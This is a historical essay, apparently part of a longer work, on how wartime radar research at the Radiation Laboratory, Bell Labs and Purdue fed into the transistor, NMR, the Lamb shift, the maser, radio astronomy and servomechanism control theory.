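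Radar designers preferred silicon to germanium because silicon units were more stable and less sensitive to temperature. By Seitz's figures, freeing an electron from its bond takes about 1.1 electronvolts in silicon but only 0.76 in germanium. The number of electrons freed by heat varies roughly as exp(−energy ÷ 2kT), where kT is about 0.025 electronvolts at room temperature. Other things being equal, germanium therefore has exp(0.34 ÷ 0.05), or about 900, times as many such electrons as silicon. As a radar set warms up, heat-freed electrons begin to overwhelm the effect of the doping.

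### How the laboratories divided the work

The Radiation Laboratory began by asking others for help. DuBridge, worried about the available crystals, telephoned Seitz in late 1940 or early 1941. By 1942 the laboratory's leaders had accepted that radar would depend on crystals for the foreseeable future, and they set up a group under Henry Torrey and Marvin Fox to guide research elsewhere. Torrey mostly studied crystal burnout.

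The participating groups met about every six weeks. Seitz remembered the discussion as almost entirely free, with a hundred or more people eventually taking part. Bell Laboratories, however, had its own long-range plans for communications, so it limited its part in the meetings to matters directly connected with its work for the Radiation Laboratory. Other groups therefore knew less about Bell's research than Bell could learn about theirs.

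Bell had the longest experience with crystals. Its engineers had used them in microwave research since 1934 and had tested about 100 materials before choosing silicon and iron pyrites. By 1939 they could make silicon that conducted easily in whichever direction a circuit designer wanted. Around 1940 Russell Ohl examined a piece of silicon that was p-type at one end and n-type at the other, and found that the boundary was an excellent rectifier and produced a strong voltage when exposed to light. This boundary, the p–n junction, later became a basic part of semiconductor electronics. Bell also adapted a British cartridge design for mass production.

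Purdue University in Indiana started much later, with a first contract of only $11,600 for the year from March 1942, according to Gartenhaus, Tubis and colleagues in *A History of Physics at Purdue*. Karl Lark-Horovitz, the head of the physics department, recruited about six faculty members and a dozen new graduate students. He had worked on crystal detectors in Vienna in the 1920s, but none of the others had experience with semiconductors. He proposed research on lead sulphide, but the group soon switched to germanium, partly because other laboratories were already studying silicon thoroughly.

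Lark-Horovitz insisted on basic research alongside the work on devices. His group purified germanium, measured how its conductivity changed with temperature and doping, and worked out its main electrical properties. In September 1942 Seymour Benzer, a graduate student, noticed that some samples could block unusually high voltages in the reverse direction. By the summer of 1943 the group had diodes (two-terminal rectifiers) that withstood up to 150 volts.

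These "high-back-voltage" diodes were poor mixers but useful in other radar circuits. Torrey and Whitmer reported that doping with tin produced them most consistently. Gartenhaus and colleagues pointed out that tin has no electrical effect in germanium, so other impurities introduced with the tin must have been responsible. The recipe was good enough for manufacture even though its inventors had misunderstood it, and Bell took on mass production in October 1943.

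### From the diode to the transistor

A diode has two terminals and normally cannot amplify. An amplifier needs a third terminal, such as the grid in a vacuum tube, where a small signal can control a larger current. According to *RCA History*, William Shockley of Bell Laboratories wrote in his notebook in December 1939 that a semiconductor amplifier was possible in principle. After the war he became joint head of a new solid-state group at Bell. Its leaders began by learning what other laboratories had done during the war, and *Microelectronics* (2001) singles out Purdue's purification of germanium as particularly important.

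Shockley wanted to control the current in a thin layer of silicon with the electric field from a nearby metal plate. The first attempts gave an effect about 1,500 times weaker than he had calculated. In March 1946 Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior from the field.

The Purdue group had evidence that fitted this idea. Benzer had pressed two similar pieces of germanium together and found that they behaved like two rectifiers facing opposite ways, so each piece must have had a barrier at its surface even without a metal contact. Ralph Bray, who had been a graduate student in the group, wrote in *A Case Study in Serendipity* (1997) that Bardeen knew of these results and that they gave him confidence in his theory.

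Late in 1947 Bardeen and Walter Brattain, an experimental physicist, overcame the shielding by putting a conducting liquid (an electrolyte) on the silicon surface. On 8 December, at Bardeen's suggestion, Brattain replaced the silicon with a slab of high-back-voltage germanium that was already in the laboratory. *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) gives the resulting power gain as 330. But the device amplified only at very low frequencies because the liquid responded slowly.

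The two men tried a solid oxide layer instead, with a small ring of gold on top. Brattain accidentally drew a spark from the gold and thought he had ruined the experiment. He carried on with his wire just outside the ring, and the current changed in the opposite direction from what he expected. Bardeen realised that the gold was probably touching the germanium and feeding holes into it.

They then left out the oxide and placed two metal points directly on n-type germanium. *The Transistor, A Semi-Conductor Triode* (Bardeen and Brattain, 1948) gave the spacing as 0.005 to 0.025 centimetres. One point, the emitter, has a small positive voltage and sends holes into the germanium. The other, the collector, has a negative voltage that attracts them. The collector is biased in its blocking direction, so its circuit has a high resistance. A small change in the emitter current produces a much larger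 change in voltage and power there. The device increased the power of a signal more than a hundredfold and worked at frequencies up to 10 MHz.

### How wartime knowledge reached Bell

Bardeen and Brattain demonstrated the transistor to Bell's managers on 23 December 1947, and Bell announced it on 30 June 1948, according to the Computer History Museum's *1947*. The museum's page on wartime diodes, *1941*, lists a Bell patent on preparing silicon, issued in 1946. These dates and those of the wartime research show which work came early enough that it could have influenced the invention.

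| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1942–45 | Purdue reports its results to cleared laboratories |
| Late 1945 | Declassification of Purdue's semiconductor research |
| June 1946 | Patent on Bell's preparation of silicon |
| January 1947 | Scaff and Ohl publish an account of Bell's silicon crystals |
| 1947 | Benzer and Bray publish Purdue results in *Physical Review* |
| December 1947 | Bardeen and Brattain make the transistor |
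| 1948 | McGraw-Hill publishes *Crystal Rectifiers* |
| June 1948 | Bell announces the transistor |

*Crystal Rectifiers* cannot have been the main way the wartime research reached Bell, which had helped to produce that research and had received the reports on which the book drew. Bell's staff had checked manuscripts for the Series, so somebody there may have seen the text early, but the company did not need it. Purdue's final report circulated widely, and Purdue's physicists also discussed their results with visitors from Bell and other companies.

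People also carried the knowledge, but the inventors named on the patent were not among them. Bardeen said in his Nobel lecture that nobody in the initial semiconductor group had worked on semiconductors during the war. He thought this let them take a fresh look while using what others had learned. Much of the practical skill came from colleagues in the same company, especially Jack Scaff, Henry Theuerer and Ohl. Pearson and Brattain wrote that the group could often ask for silicon or germanium with a specified amount of a given impurity and get it quickly.

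The germanium has the clearest link to radar, although sources disagree about who made it. According to *RCA History*, Purdue supplied the germanium for the first transistor, and Bardeen said in a later interview that "we had their germanium available". But Bardeen and Brattain thanked Scaff and Theuerer for it in their announcement, which is better evidence because they wrote it within months of the experiments. Bell had been responsible for mass-producing Purdue's diodes since 1943, so Bardeen may have meant germanium of the Purdue type.

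The Series came too late to help invent the transistor, but it was in time to help other people copy and improve it. In a footnote to their announcement, Bardeen and Brattain referred readers to chapter 12 of *Crystal Rectifiers* for how to prepare the germanium. Torrey and Whitmer had noted in the book's preface that, for security reasons, most of the literature on crystals was still in reports that had not been published in journals. Now a physicist who had never held a clearance could, in the same year, learn about the new device and look up how to make its main ingredient.

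### Purdue's near miss

Purdue's physicists had seen signs of the transistor effect during the war without recognising them. Bray's first task as a student was to check whether germanium samples were uniform by measuring the resistance just beneath a metal point. He got values 10 to 100 times lower than they should have been. The metal point was injecting holes into the germanium, as the emitter of a transistor does, and these extra charge carriers lowered the resistance.

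Another member of the group, Hubert Yearian, found that the diodes became strangely inefficient at high frequencies. The contact injected holes when the voltage swung forward and collected some of them when it swung back. Bray later realised that a single point was acting as emitter and collector in turn.

The group described these puzzles in its final report, but nobody who read the report or heard the results explained them. Bray thought he and his colleagues might have stumbled on the transistor if they had put a second probe near the first. He believed they missed it mainly because, unlike Bardeen and Brattain, they were not looking for an amplifier. Conditions at Purdue also made a discovery less likely. Everyone answered to Lark-Horovitz, and there was little informal discussion. After the war most of the professors returned to their earlier subjects, and by 1947 there was "barely a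 group left".

Even so, Bardeen and Brattain feared that Purdue would publish first, since Bell kept the transistor secret for six months while it prepared patent applications. Bardeen told Seitz that he and Brattain had visited Purdue during this time, and that Lark-Horovitz had said there must be a way to make a semiconductor triode and asked if they had any suggestions. Seitz dated the visit to 1947, but that would leave only the last days of December, so early 1948 is more likely.

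When Bray read the Bell papers in July 1948, he immediately saw what his own measurements meant. By then researchers at Bell were already settling the question with new experiments, and he was too late to contribute. This is a small but unusually clear example of the harm secrecy can do, because we know who lost the chance to do the follow-on work. The secrecy was commercial. The military had released Purdue's results more than two years earlier, but their release alone had not been enough for anyone to understand them.

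### Did the war hasten the transistor?

Seitz believed that the wartime research laid the groundwork for the transistor, and Bardeen called advances in purifying germanium and silicon in the 1940s essential to it. Seitz had reason to be generous to his own research, and Bardeen to his colleagues, but Shockley's field-effect experiment offers some support for their view. Huff (2000) listed a test with evaporated silicon in the spring of 1945, which showed no effect, and one with evaporated high-back-voltage germanium in the autumn of 1947, which showed some. The experimenters and probably their methods had also changed, so the material may not fully explain the difference. Germanium was not strictly necessary, since Bardeen and Brattain also reported the transistor effect in silicon. Their good silicon came partly from radar research, but Bell had been improving silicon since about 1935.

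Bell also had much of what else it needed for the transistor before the war. Alan Wilson had published the quantum theory of semiconductors in 1931, and physicists in Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had published theories of rectification by 1939. Shockley had written down the aim of making a semiconductor amplifier, and Ohl had discovered the p–n junction. The war interrupted this work. Shockley, Brattain and Bardeen spent those years on other subjects, and Pearson and Brattain wrote that results from the late 1930s that scientists would normally have published were kept secret.

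Even so, the war probably brought the transistor forward. The government paid several laboratories to purify and measure two simple semiconductors, silicon and germanium, at the same time, and had them share the results. Most earlier experiments had used copper oxide and selenium, which are much harder to control. Bell might have invented the transistor with silicon alone, but it had less reason to study germanium, which Scaff and Ohl did not name among the materials Bell had tested before the war. Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists who had done wartime research related to radar detectors, also built a transistor in Paris, and the French government announced it in May 1949. A visitor from Bell found it hard to tell whether they had done so independently. If they had, radar research led to the same device in two places. Nobody can say how many years the war saved, because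 we don't know what Shockley and Brattain would have done if it had not interrupted their work.

It is also doubtful that Bell would have shared its knowledge freely in peacetime. In the American Institute of Physics interview *Walter Brattain*, Brattain described a long struggle to publish his prewar research on copper oxide. The company eventually allowed an article in its own magazine in 1941, and his full account appeared only in 1951. Purdue's germanium research began later, under military secrecy, but was open to everyone by the end of 1945.

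The wartime materials were only a starting point. Du Pont's silicon was unsuitable for transistors because injected carriers disappeared in it too quickly, and the company chose not to refine it further. The first transistors used germanium with about one impurity atom in 100 million, and by 1956 the best material had about one in 10 billion. Shockley worked out a sturdier design, the junction transistor, within weeks of the first demonstration, but Bell did not build one until 1950. The junction transistor needed large, uniform single crystals, which nobody had grown for radar.

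## Microwave equipment and postwar physics: magnetic resonance, the Lamb shift and the maser

During the Radiation Laboratory's last year, professors who would soon return to their universities met to discuss what research they could do with the new radio and microwave techniques. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Dutch physicist who began working with some of them in 1946, described these meetings in *Robert Vivian Pound* (Bloembergen, 2011), his memoir of a staff member. Over the next nine years, wartime techniques contributed to four well-known results: nuclear magnetic resonance in ordinary matter, the Lamb shift in hydrogen, the radio detection of hydrogen in space, and the maser. All four came from universities, so commercial secrecy, which held back news of the transistor, affected them much less.

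### Nuclear magnetic resonance

The nucleus of a hydrogen atom is a single proton, which behaves like a tiny spinning magnet. In a magnetic field, the proton's axis circles around the direction of the field, much as the axis of a leaning top circles around the vertical. A stronger field makes it circle faster, by 42.6 MHz for each tesla. The first successful experiment used a field of about 0.7 tesla (7,000 gauss), which gives:

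42.6 MHz per tesla × 0.7 tesla ≈ 30 MHz

A radio wave at this frequency can tip the protons over, and they absorb a little of its energy as they turn. At other frequencies almost nothing happens, so physicists call the effect a resonance. The signal is weak because protons pointing in opposite directions nearly cancel. Even in a field of 1 tesla, the surplus pointing along the field is only about one in a million at room temperature, according to Bloch's Nobel lecture, *The principle of nuclear induction* (1952).

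Isidor Rabi had discovered nuclear magnetic resonance at Columbia in the 1930s, using beams of molecules in a vacuum, and had published his findings. Nobody had yet detected the resonance in an ordinary solid or liquid. The Dutch physicist Cornelis Gorter tried in 1936 and 1942, and failed both times.

Radar mixers commonly lowered the echo's frequency to about 30 MHz, so engineers had spent years building amplifiers for that frequency that added very little noise. Robert Pound led the Radiation Laboratory's section on mixers, and Henry Torrey had helped to lead its work on crystal rectifiers. They and Edward Purcell, a physicist on leave from Harvard, detected the resonance in paraffin wax in December 1945.

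The three men made the discovery while they were still writing their volumes of the Series, as accounts of it often say. Pound recalled in an interview (*Robert Pound*, Sopka, 1976) that he and Torrey shared an office in the writing project that autumn and often walked to lunch together. One day Purcell came along and asked why Rabi's experiment would not work in solids. Torrey, who had written his thesis under Rabi, tried to remember the objections. They worked on the idea in their spare time. Pound was meanwhile writing *Microwave Mixers*, volume 16, and Bloembergen said that Pound and Purcell were still writing full time in 1946.

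The discovery is usually credited to Harvard, although MIT was paying all three men. *NMR–Grandmother of MRI*, in Physical Review Focus, places the experiment at MIT, but Purcell recalled trying and failing to borrow a magnet there. He found one in a wooden shed outside Harvard's physics building, where a colleague had used it to study cosmic rays. Much of the other apparatus was leftover radar equipment (Horowitz, *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance*, 2019).

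Pound built a brass resonator about 20 centimetres across and filled it with paraffin, which contains many protons. The three knew from their microwave work that paraffin absorbs very little radio energy in other ways, so absorption by the protons would stand out. They sent in a 30 MHz signal and slowly changed the magnetic field while watching for a dip in the output.

Purcell and his colleagues did not know how long the protons would take to line up with the field. Their best guess was a few hours, so Purcell turned on the magnet at about seven in the morning on Saturday 15 December. They expected the resonance at a magnet current of 73 amperes and searched almost 10 percent to either side without finding it. Late in the day, Pound suggested turning the magnet up as far as it would go. On the way back down, the signal appeared at about 80 amperes. They had misjudged the field by only 2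 percent, but the magnet was close to its limit, where a little more field takes a lot more current. Purcell later learned that the protons in paraffin needed about a ten-thousandth of a second to line up, so nearly all of the wait had been unnecessary.

Felix Bloch, William Hansen and Martin Packard found the same effect in water at Stanford a few weeks later. Neither group knew about the other's work. Bloch had spent part of the war at a Harvard laboratory that developed ways of jamming radar, and Hansen had lectured on microwaves at the Radiation Laboratory. Hansen's lectures had convinced Pound to seek a transfer there.

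The Stanford group treated the protons as a very weak radio transmitter. One coil tipped them over, and a second, at right angles to the first, picked up the voltage they produced as they circled. The group's detailed paper, *Nuclear induction experiment* (1946), describes the problem as detecting an oscillating field of about five millionths of a gauss, roughly 100,000 times weaker than the Earth's field. Bloch calculated that a cubic centimetre of water would give about a millivolt, well above a receiver's noise. He said his wartime acquaintance with radio had suggested the method.

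However, the experiments did not need microwaves. The Stanford apparatus ran at 7.76 MHz, an ordinary short-wave radio frequency. Bloch also thought Gorter had failed mainly because the nuclei in his samples took too long to line up, and better electronics would not have fixed that. Radar gave both groups sensitive receivers and the skill to use them, but their choice of sample also mattered. In Kazan in 1944, Yevgeny Zavoisky found a similar resonance in electrons without access to anything like the Radiation Laboratory. Someone would probably have found the nuclear effect within a few years anyway.

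Pake (1993), in *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance in Bulk Matter*, adopts the historian John Rigden's suggestion that radar also influenced how Purcell thought. During the war, Purcell had worked on radar at 1.25 centimetres, a wavelength at which water vapour absorbs radio waves. He likewise imagined the proton experiment as matter absorbing energy from a wave. Bloch, who had measured the magnetism of the neutron, pictured the protons as spinning tops. When the two men met in April 1946, they realised that they had found the same thing.

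The result hardly depended on declassification. Proton magnetism was not a military secret, the discoverers already had the radar knowledge they needed, and they sent their letter to *Physical Review* on 24 December 1945. Bloembergen, an outsider, caught up quickly in his first year. He reached Harvard from the Netherlands in February 1946, became Purcell's first graduate student and built new apparatus under Purcell and Pound, both radar veterans. *Microwave Mixers* did not come out until 1948, too late to have taught him much. His paper with Purcell and Pound, published the same year, explains how molecular motion sharpens the resonance and became one of the most cited in physics.

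Other researchers soon found uses that the discoverers had not expected. Electrons around a nucleus slightly weaken the magnetic field there, so hydrogen nuclei in different parts of a molecule resonate at slightly different frequencies. Chemists use these differences to work out the molecule's structure. In medical imaging, the scanner varies the field across the patient's body, so a signal's frequency shows where it comes from. A change of 1 gauss per centimetre shifts the proton frequency by about 4,260 hertz per centimetre. Paul Lauterbur proposed a version of this method in 1973, and by Horowitz's count doctors had since performed more than a billion scans.

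Bloch invited the Harvard group to share a patent, but Purcell declined, apparently because he thought such discoveries should belong to everyone. Stanford filed its application on 23 December 1946, one day short of a year after *Physical Review* received the Harvard letter. In this case the patent did not delay publication.

### The Lamb shift

Columbia's radar laboratory, which had worked at wavelengths near 1 centimetre, continued after the war with money from the Army's Signal Corps. In 1947 Willis Lamb and his student Robert Retherford used microwaves there to find an error in the best existing theory of the hydrogen atom.

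Paul Dirac's 1928 theory, which combined quantum mechanics with relativity, predicted that two of hydrogen's excited states, S and P for short, have exactly the same energy. A third state, upper P, lies higher by an amount that corresponds to a frequency of about 10,950 MHz, or a wavelength of 2.7 centimetres. By the late 1930s some physicists suspected, from hydrogen's red light, that the energies of S and P were not quite equal. But the atoms in a gas move at different speeds, which at room temperature blurs the frequency of the light by nearly 6,000 MHz, so a difference of 1,000 MHz was very hard to see.

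Microwaves can drive an atom directly from one of these states to another, which avoids most of the blur. In the 1930s a few physicists had tried and failed to detect hydrogen's absorption of short radio waves. Lamb read about their attempts in a textbook while teaching a course in the summer of 1945. He was a theorist, but he had spent the war working on magnetrons and knew that good sources of 3-centimetre microwaves now existed.

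Lamb and Retherford heated hydrogen gas to split its molecules into atoms, which they let out in a beam. They fired electrons at the beam to put a few atoms into the S state. Atoms in that state cannot easily give up their energy as light, so they lasted long enough to reach a metal plate, where they knocked out electrons that produced a small current.

The atoms passed through microwaves on their way to the plate. At the right frequency, an atom jumped from S to one of the P states, lost its energy in about two billionths of a second and could no longer knock an electron out of the plate, so the current fell. Lamb and Retherford kept the microwave frequency fixed and varied a magnetic field, which changes the atom's energies by calculable amounts. They then worked out what the energies would be without the field.

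The S state turned out to be about 1,000 MHz above the lower P state (the modern figure is 1,058 MHz). The jump from S to the upper P state therefore needed microwaves with a wavelength of about 3.0 centimetres instead of the predicted 2.7. The shift is less than one two-millionth of the energy needed to excite the atom from its ground state.

Theorists already suspected that an electron's interaction with its own electromagnetic field should change its energy, but their calculations gave an infinite answer. Lamb's result showed that the true answer was finite and small. Soon after hearing it at a conference in June 1947, Hans Bethe subtracted the infinite part that a free electron would also have, which left about 1,040 MHz. Richard Feynman, Julian Schwinger and others developed this kind of subtraction into modern quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact.

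Schwinger also learned a useful habit while working on waveguide theory at the Radiation Laboratory. Engineers there described a complicated waveguide joint by a few measurable numbers and ignored the fields inside it. Schwinger later said that this habit had helped him to separate what an experiment could measure from the parts of a theory that it could not reach. None of the 28 volumes was about quantum electrodynamics, so declassification officers could not have planned this benefit.

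Lamb brought the knowledge he needed for the experiment from a secret project to an open one in the same laboratory, so he and Retherford did not need the release of anyone else's work to make the measurement. Declassification did allow them to describe their apparatus freely, and it helped others to repeat and improve the measurement. They began their paper of August 1947 by crediting wartime advances in microwave techniques at wavelengths of about 3 centimetres.

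### Ammonia and the maser

Radar at 1.25 centimetres disappointed the military because water vapour absorbed so much of the signal that the sets had a short range in damp air. Charles Townes, a physicist designing radar at Bell Laboratories, had warned of this. The failure helped physics because it left good equipment that the services hardly wanted, and because absorption by a gas was worth studying in itself.

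Ammonia absorbs strongly at almost the same wavelength. Its molecule is a low pyramid, with three hydrogen atoms at the base and a nitrogen atom at the top. The nitrogen can pass through the base to the other side, like an umbrella turning inside out, and this motion has a natural frequency of about 24,000 MHz. Claud Cleeton and Neal Williams of the University of Michigan detected the absorption in 1934 with magnetrons they had built themselves, but saw only one broad band.

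In 1946 three groups separated the band into many sharp lines: Brebis Bleaney and R. P. Penrose at Oxford, William Good at Westinghouse, and Townes at Bell.

Two of the three groups worked outside universities, but most companies saw no product in the subject and soon dropped it. Townes moved to Columbia in 1948. The exact frequencies of a molecule's spectral lines reveal its shape and the distances between its atoms, and they are steady enough to run a clock. During the war, as a sideline to his official work, Pound had thought of locking a microwave oscillator to an ammonia line, and he hoped to use such clocks to test the theory of relativity. The US National Bureau of Standards announced an ammonia clock in 1949.

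Townes wanted to use molecules to produce microwaves as well as absorb them. Albert Einstein had worked out the principle in 1917, as Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* explains. A wave of the right frequency can push a molecule from a lower energy state to a higher one, which weakens the wave. It can equally make a molecule in the higher state drop down and release its energy, which strengthens the wave. In ammonia gas at room temperature, the lower state holds about 0.4 percent more molecules than the upper one, so the gas weakens the wave overall, whereas an amplifier needs more molecules in the upper state.

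Purcell and Pound achieved such a reversal in 1951 with the nuclei in a crystal of lithium fluoride. They lined the nuclei up with a magnetic field and then reversed the field within about a microsecond, too quickly for the nuclei to follow. This left most of the nuclei in the higher energy state, where they stayed for seconds or minutes. Bloembergen called this experiment an important forerunner of the maser.

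In April 1951 Townes was in Washington for a meeting of a Navy committee that wanted sources of shorter waves. On a park bench before the meeting, he thought of a way to keep the process going. He would send a beam of ammonia between charged electrodes, which would push aside molecules in the lower energy state and steer those in the upper state into a metal cavity tuned to about 24,000 MHz. A few molecules would give up their energy, the wave in the cavity would make others do the same, and with enough molecules the wave would sustain itself.

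Townes, James Gordon and Herbert Zeiger had the device working in April 1954. They called it a maser, for microwave amplification by stimulated emission of radiation. Its power was tiny, but its frequency was extremely steady. In 1956 Bloembergen proposed a maser that used a crystal, and this type made an excellent low-noise amplifier. In 1960 Theodore Maiman built the first laser, which applies the same principle to light.

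The maser's source, cavity and detector came from radar, and Townes brought his experience from Bell Labs. By 1954 the basic techniques had been declassified for years, and his younger colleagues could look them up in the Radiation Laboratory Series. Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the same idea independently in Moscow and shared the 1964 Nobel Prize with Townes. The maser was therefore not the product of one country's secret research, though Soviet physicists had also worked on radar during the war.

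### Radio astronomy

Secrecy had a more visible effect on radio astronomy. Karl Jansky of Bell Laboratories had discovered radio waves from the Milky Way and published the result in 1933, but few astronomers took an interest. In February 1942 James Hey traced interference with British Army radar to the Sun. A few months later G. C. Southworth, the Bell engineer who had revived the crystal detector, detected microwaves from the Sun. Both results stayed secret. Grote Reber, a radio engineer in Illinois who had built a dish in his yard, then discovered the Sun's radio waves independently and published his results in 1944, before either Southworth or Hey could. Reber had repeated work already done in secret, although astronomy lost only about two years.

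The Radiation Laboratory's main contribution was an instrument. Every warm object gives off faint radio noise, in proportion to its temperature, and Robert Dicke wanted to measure this noise to find out how much the atmosphere absorbed at about 1.25 centimetres. The difficulty was that the receiver produced far more noise than the sky. Averaging helps, because random fluctuations tend to cancel out:

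smallest detectable change ≈ receiver noise ÷ √(bandwidth × averaging time)

Suppose a receiver's noise is equivalent to a temperature of 3,000 kelvin and its bandwidth is 10 MHz. Averaging for one second reduces the fluctuations to 3,000 ÷ √10,000,000, or about 1 kelvin. But if the amplifier's gain drifts by 1 percent, the reading changes by 30 kelvin and hides the result. Dicke therefore switched the receiver about 30 times a second between the antenna and an object at a known temperature, and recorded only the difference. Slow drifts affected both readings equally and cancelled out. The switching roughly doubled the random error, to 2 kelvin in this example, but that was still much smaller than the 30-kelvin error from drift.

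Dicke published the design in 1946, before any volume of the Series appeared. He and his colleagues also reported that radiation from space at these wavelengths was below 20 kelvin. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories announced faint radiation of about 3 kelvin from the whole sky, the remnant of the hot early universe. They had compared the sky with a cold reference source, as Dicke's method suggested, and amplified the signal with a solid-state maser.

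Radio astronomers could use such receivers to look for hydrogen, the most common element in space. The electron and proton in a hydrogen atom are both small magnets, and the atom has slightly more energy when their spins point in the same direction than when they point in opposite directions. When the electron flips to the opposite direction, the atom emits a radio wave with a frequency of 1,420 MHz and a wavelength of 21 centimetres. An undisturbed atom does this only about once in 11 million years, but the galaxy contains enough hydrogen to produce a steady signal. Hendrik van de Hulst, working in the occupied Netherlands with no connection to Allied radar, predicted the signal in 1944.

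Purcell and his student Harold Ewen detected the 21-centimetre hydrogen line at Harvard on 25 March 1951, using a horn antenna that stuck out of a laboratory window. They adapted Dicke's method by switching the receiver between two nearby frequencies, only one of which contained the line. A private grant of $500 paid for some of the equipment, and they borrowed much of the rest. They described the method to van de Hulst, who was visiting Harvard. In May, a Dutch group that had been searching with a German wartime radar antenna also found the line. The Harvard and Dutch papers appeared together in *Nature* that September, along with confirmation from Australia.

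Astronomers then used the line to map the galaxy. Its frequency rises by about 47 kilohertz when hydrogen moves toward the Earth at 10 kilometres a second, so they could measure a cloud's motion from the shift and use that to estimate its position. Of the four results, this one depended most on the release of wartime work, because radio astronomers in several countries needed to learn about solar noise and sensitive receivers from published papers. Even so, the Harvard discovery came through Purcell, who already knew the techniques.

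### Did military money redirect physics?

The armed services kept paying for physics after the war. Kaiser (2020), in *Physics in the 20th Century*, cites the historian Paul Forman's finding that the military provided 96 percent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. These figures almost certainly include money from the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that made nuclear weapons. Peter Galison wrote in *Physics between War and Peace* that every part of science funding changed.

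In a 1987 article, Forman argued that military support had changed what American physicists studied as well as how much they could do. He thought the military was using the physicists, although they believed they were using its money for their own purposes. He argued that its money, equipment and advisory committees drew them toward techniques and devices, and toward exploiting known effects instead of looking for new principles. He took much of his evidence from masers and atomic clocks. Forman (1985) had already written a history of the atomic clock, which he thought was fully established by 1964, both as a practical instrument and as a concept.

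The maser fits his argument well. Townes worked in a laboratory funded by the armed services, used equipment left over from radar, and thought of the maser while advising the Navy. Ammonia became a popular subject partly because suitable equipment was cheap. But the Lamb shift was measured in the same laboratory with the same kind of support, and it changed fundamental theory without leading to any weapon.

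Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, agreed that defence agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but concluded that physics flourished under them. The growth included high-energy particle physics as well as the branches of electronics that the military wanted. Kevles also doubted that physics had a natural course from which money could divert it. His objection to the idea of a single "true" physics is fair, but physicists could still have studied different things under different patrons, and some of those might have benefited the public more than others.

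Joan Bromberg, a historian of the laser, questioned whether work on devices competed with fundamental physics. In a 2006 study of the laser physicist Marlan Scully, she showed that he worked on military devices and the foundations of quantum theory at the same time, and that each helped the other. One career cannot represent a whole discipline, but Pound's was similar in that years of work on precise frequencies led him to a fundamental question. He never built the ammonia clock he wanted for testing relativity, but in 1960 he and Glen Rebka measured how gravity changed the frequency of gamma rays over a height of about 22 metres at Harvard.

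Pake imagined a government project, set up in 1946 to invent a new kind of medical imaging, and asked who in it would have suggested measuring the magnetism of atomic nuclei. Probably nobody would have. The example supports Forman's worry about research directed at known uses. But military support did not always direct research closely, since the three men who found the resonance in paraffin were on a government-funded payroll to write books about radar, and nobody had asked them to study protons.

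Forman's figures show who paid, but not what physicists would have done with other money. Total spending was also rising fast, so a subject could receive a smaller share and still grow. The supply of skilled people was harder to expand than budgets, and this may have slowed radio astronomy in the United States. The country had the largest radar laboratory, but British and Australian groups led the field for most of the 1950s. A likely reason is that American radar physicists had many well-funded alternatives, especially in nuclear physics, while radar groups in Britain and Australia moved into astronomy together.

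War work displaced fundamental research most clearly during the war itself. Pound estimated that half of the country's distinguished physicists were at the Radiation Laboratory, and he remembered no fundamental physics going on there. Bloch had measured the neutron's magnetism to within about 1 percent in 1939 and wanted to do better, but he returned to the problem only toward the end of the war. His search for a more accurate way to measure magnetic fields led him to nuclear induction. Vannevar Bush, in a passage quoted by the Manhattan Institute, said that wartime advances were possible only because of "a large backlog of scientific data" from prewar basic research. Rabi's beam experiments, Gorter's failed experiments and the Michigan ammonia experiment were all part of that backlog, and physicists added little to it between 1940 and 1945.

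## Control theory, signal detection and pulse circuits

Some of the Radiation Laboratory's most widely useful knowledge consisted of methods for making a motor follow a moving target, deciding whether a faint mark on a screen is an echo, and measuring a few millionths of a second. An engineer could learn these methods by reading about them, without a magnetron or a sample of germanium. Publication therefore mattered more here than it had for the transistor or magnetic resonance, whose discoverers already had the wartime knowledge they needed.

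### Following an aircraft

Early in the war, radar operators tracked an aircraft by turning a handwheel to keep a marker on its echo. One of the laboratory's first three projects was to make the antenna follow the aircraft automatically. Mindell (1996) explains in *Datum for its Own Annihilation* that the engineers tilted the beam slightly away from the antenna's axis and spun it around the axis thirty times a second. The echo stayed equally strong throughout each rotation if the aircraft was on the axis, but if it was to one side, the echo grew stronger each time the beam swung that way, which showed where the antenna had to turn. The group first tried this on an MIT roof in May 1941. The Army later ordered more than a thousand of the production model, the SCR-584, which could track an aircraft to within a twentieth of a degree.

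The antenna drive was a servomechanism, a machine that measures its own error and uses the measurement to drive a motor that reduces it. Engineers call this use of the result to correct the machine feedback. In the simplest design, the antenna turns at a speed proportional to the error:

turning speed = K × error

If an aircraft flying at 150 metres a second crosses in front of the radar 3 kilometres away, its bearing changes by about 2.9 degrees a second. The antenna can turn that fast only if some error remains between its direction and the aircraft's bearing to drive it. This error settles at 2.9 ÷ K degrees, where K is the loop gain. With K at 20 per second, the antenna lags by 0.14 degrees, or about 7.5 metres at that distance, and doubling K would halve the lag.

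Delay limits how far a designer can raise K. Radar signals are noisy, partly because the strongest reflection shifts from one part of the aircraft to another, so the circuits have to average the signal over a short time. The motor also takes time to respond. Suppose these effects together delay each correction by 0.04 seconds, and the antenna happens to wobble at 6.25 cycles a second. The delay is then a quarter of a cycle. The antenna loses another quarter because the motor controls its speed, and speed takes time to change position. The correction arrives half a cycle late, when the antenna has already swung the other way, and pushes it further out. Compared with the original wobble, the size of this push is:

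K ÷ (2π × 6.25) ≈ K ÷ 39

With the gain K at 20, the push is about half the size of the wobble, so the wobble dies away. With K at 40, the push is slightly larger than the wobble, and the antenna's swings keep growing. In this example, the designer cannot halve the tracking error just by doubling the gain.

Harry Nyquist of Bell Laboratories had published a general test for this kind of instability in 1932, for telephone amplifiers. The designer works out how much larger or smaller a signal is, and how much later, after one trip around the loop. If G stands for that change, the antenna's motion compared with the target's is:

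G ÷ (1 + G)

When G is −1, the signal returns at the same size and half a cycle late. The formula then divides by zero, which means the antenna can keep swinging even if the target stands still.

Albert Hall, at MIT's separate Servomechanisms Laboratory, found a quick way to apply this to gun and radar drives. He plotted G as a curve and laid it over a set of circles. Each circle joined the points where the antenna would exaggerate the target's motion by the same amount. Hall's 1943 thesis first appeared as a confidential document, according to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*.

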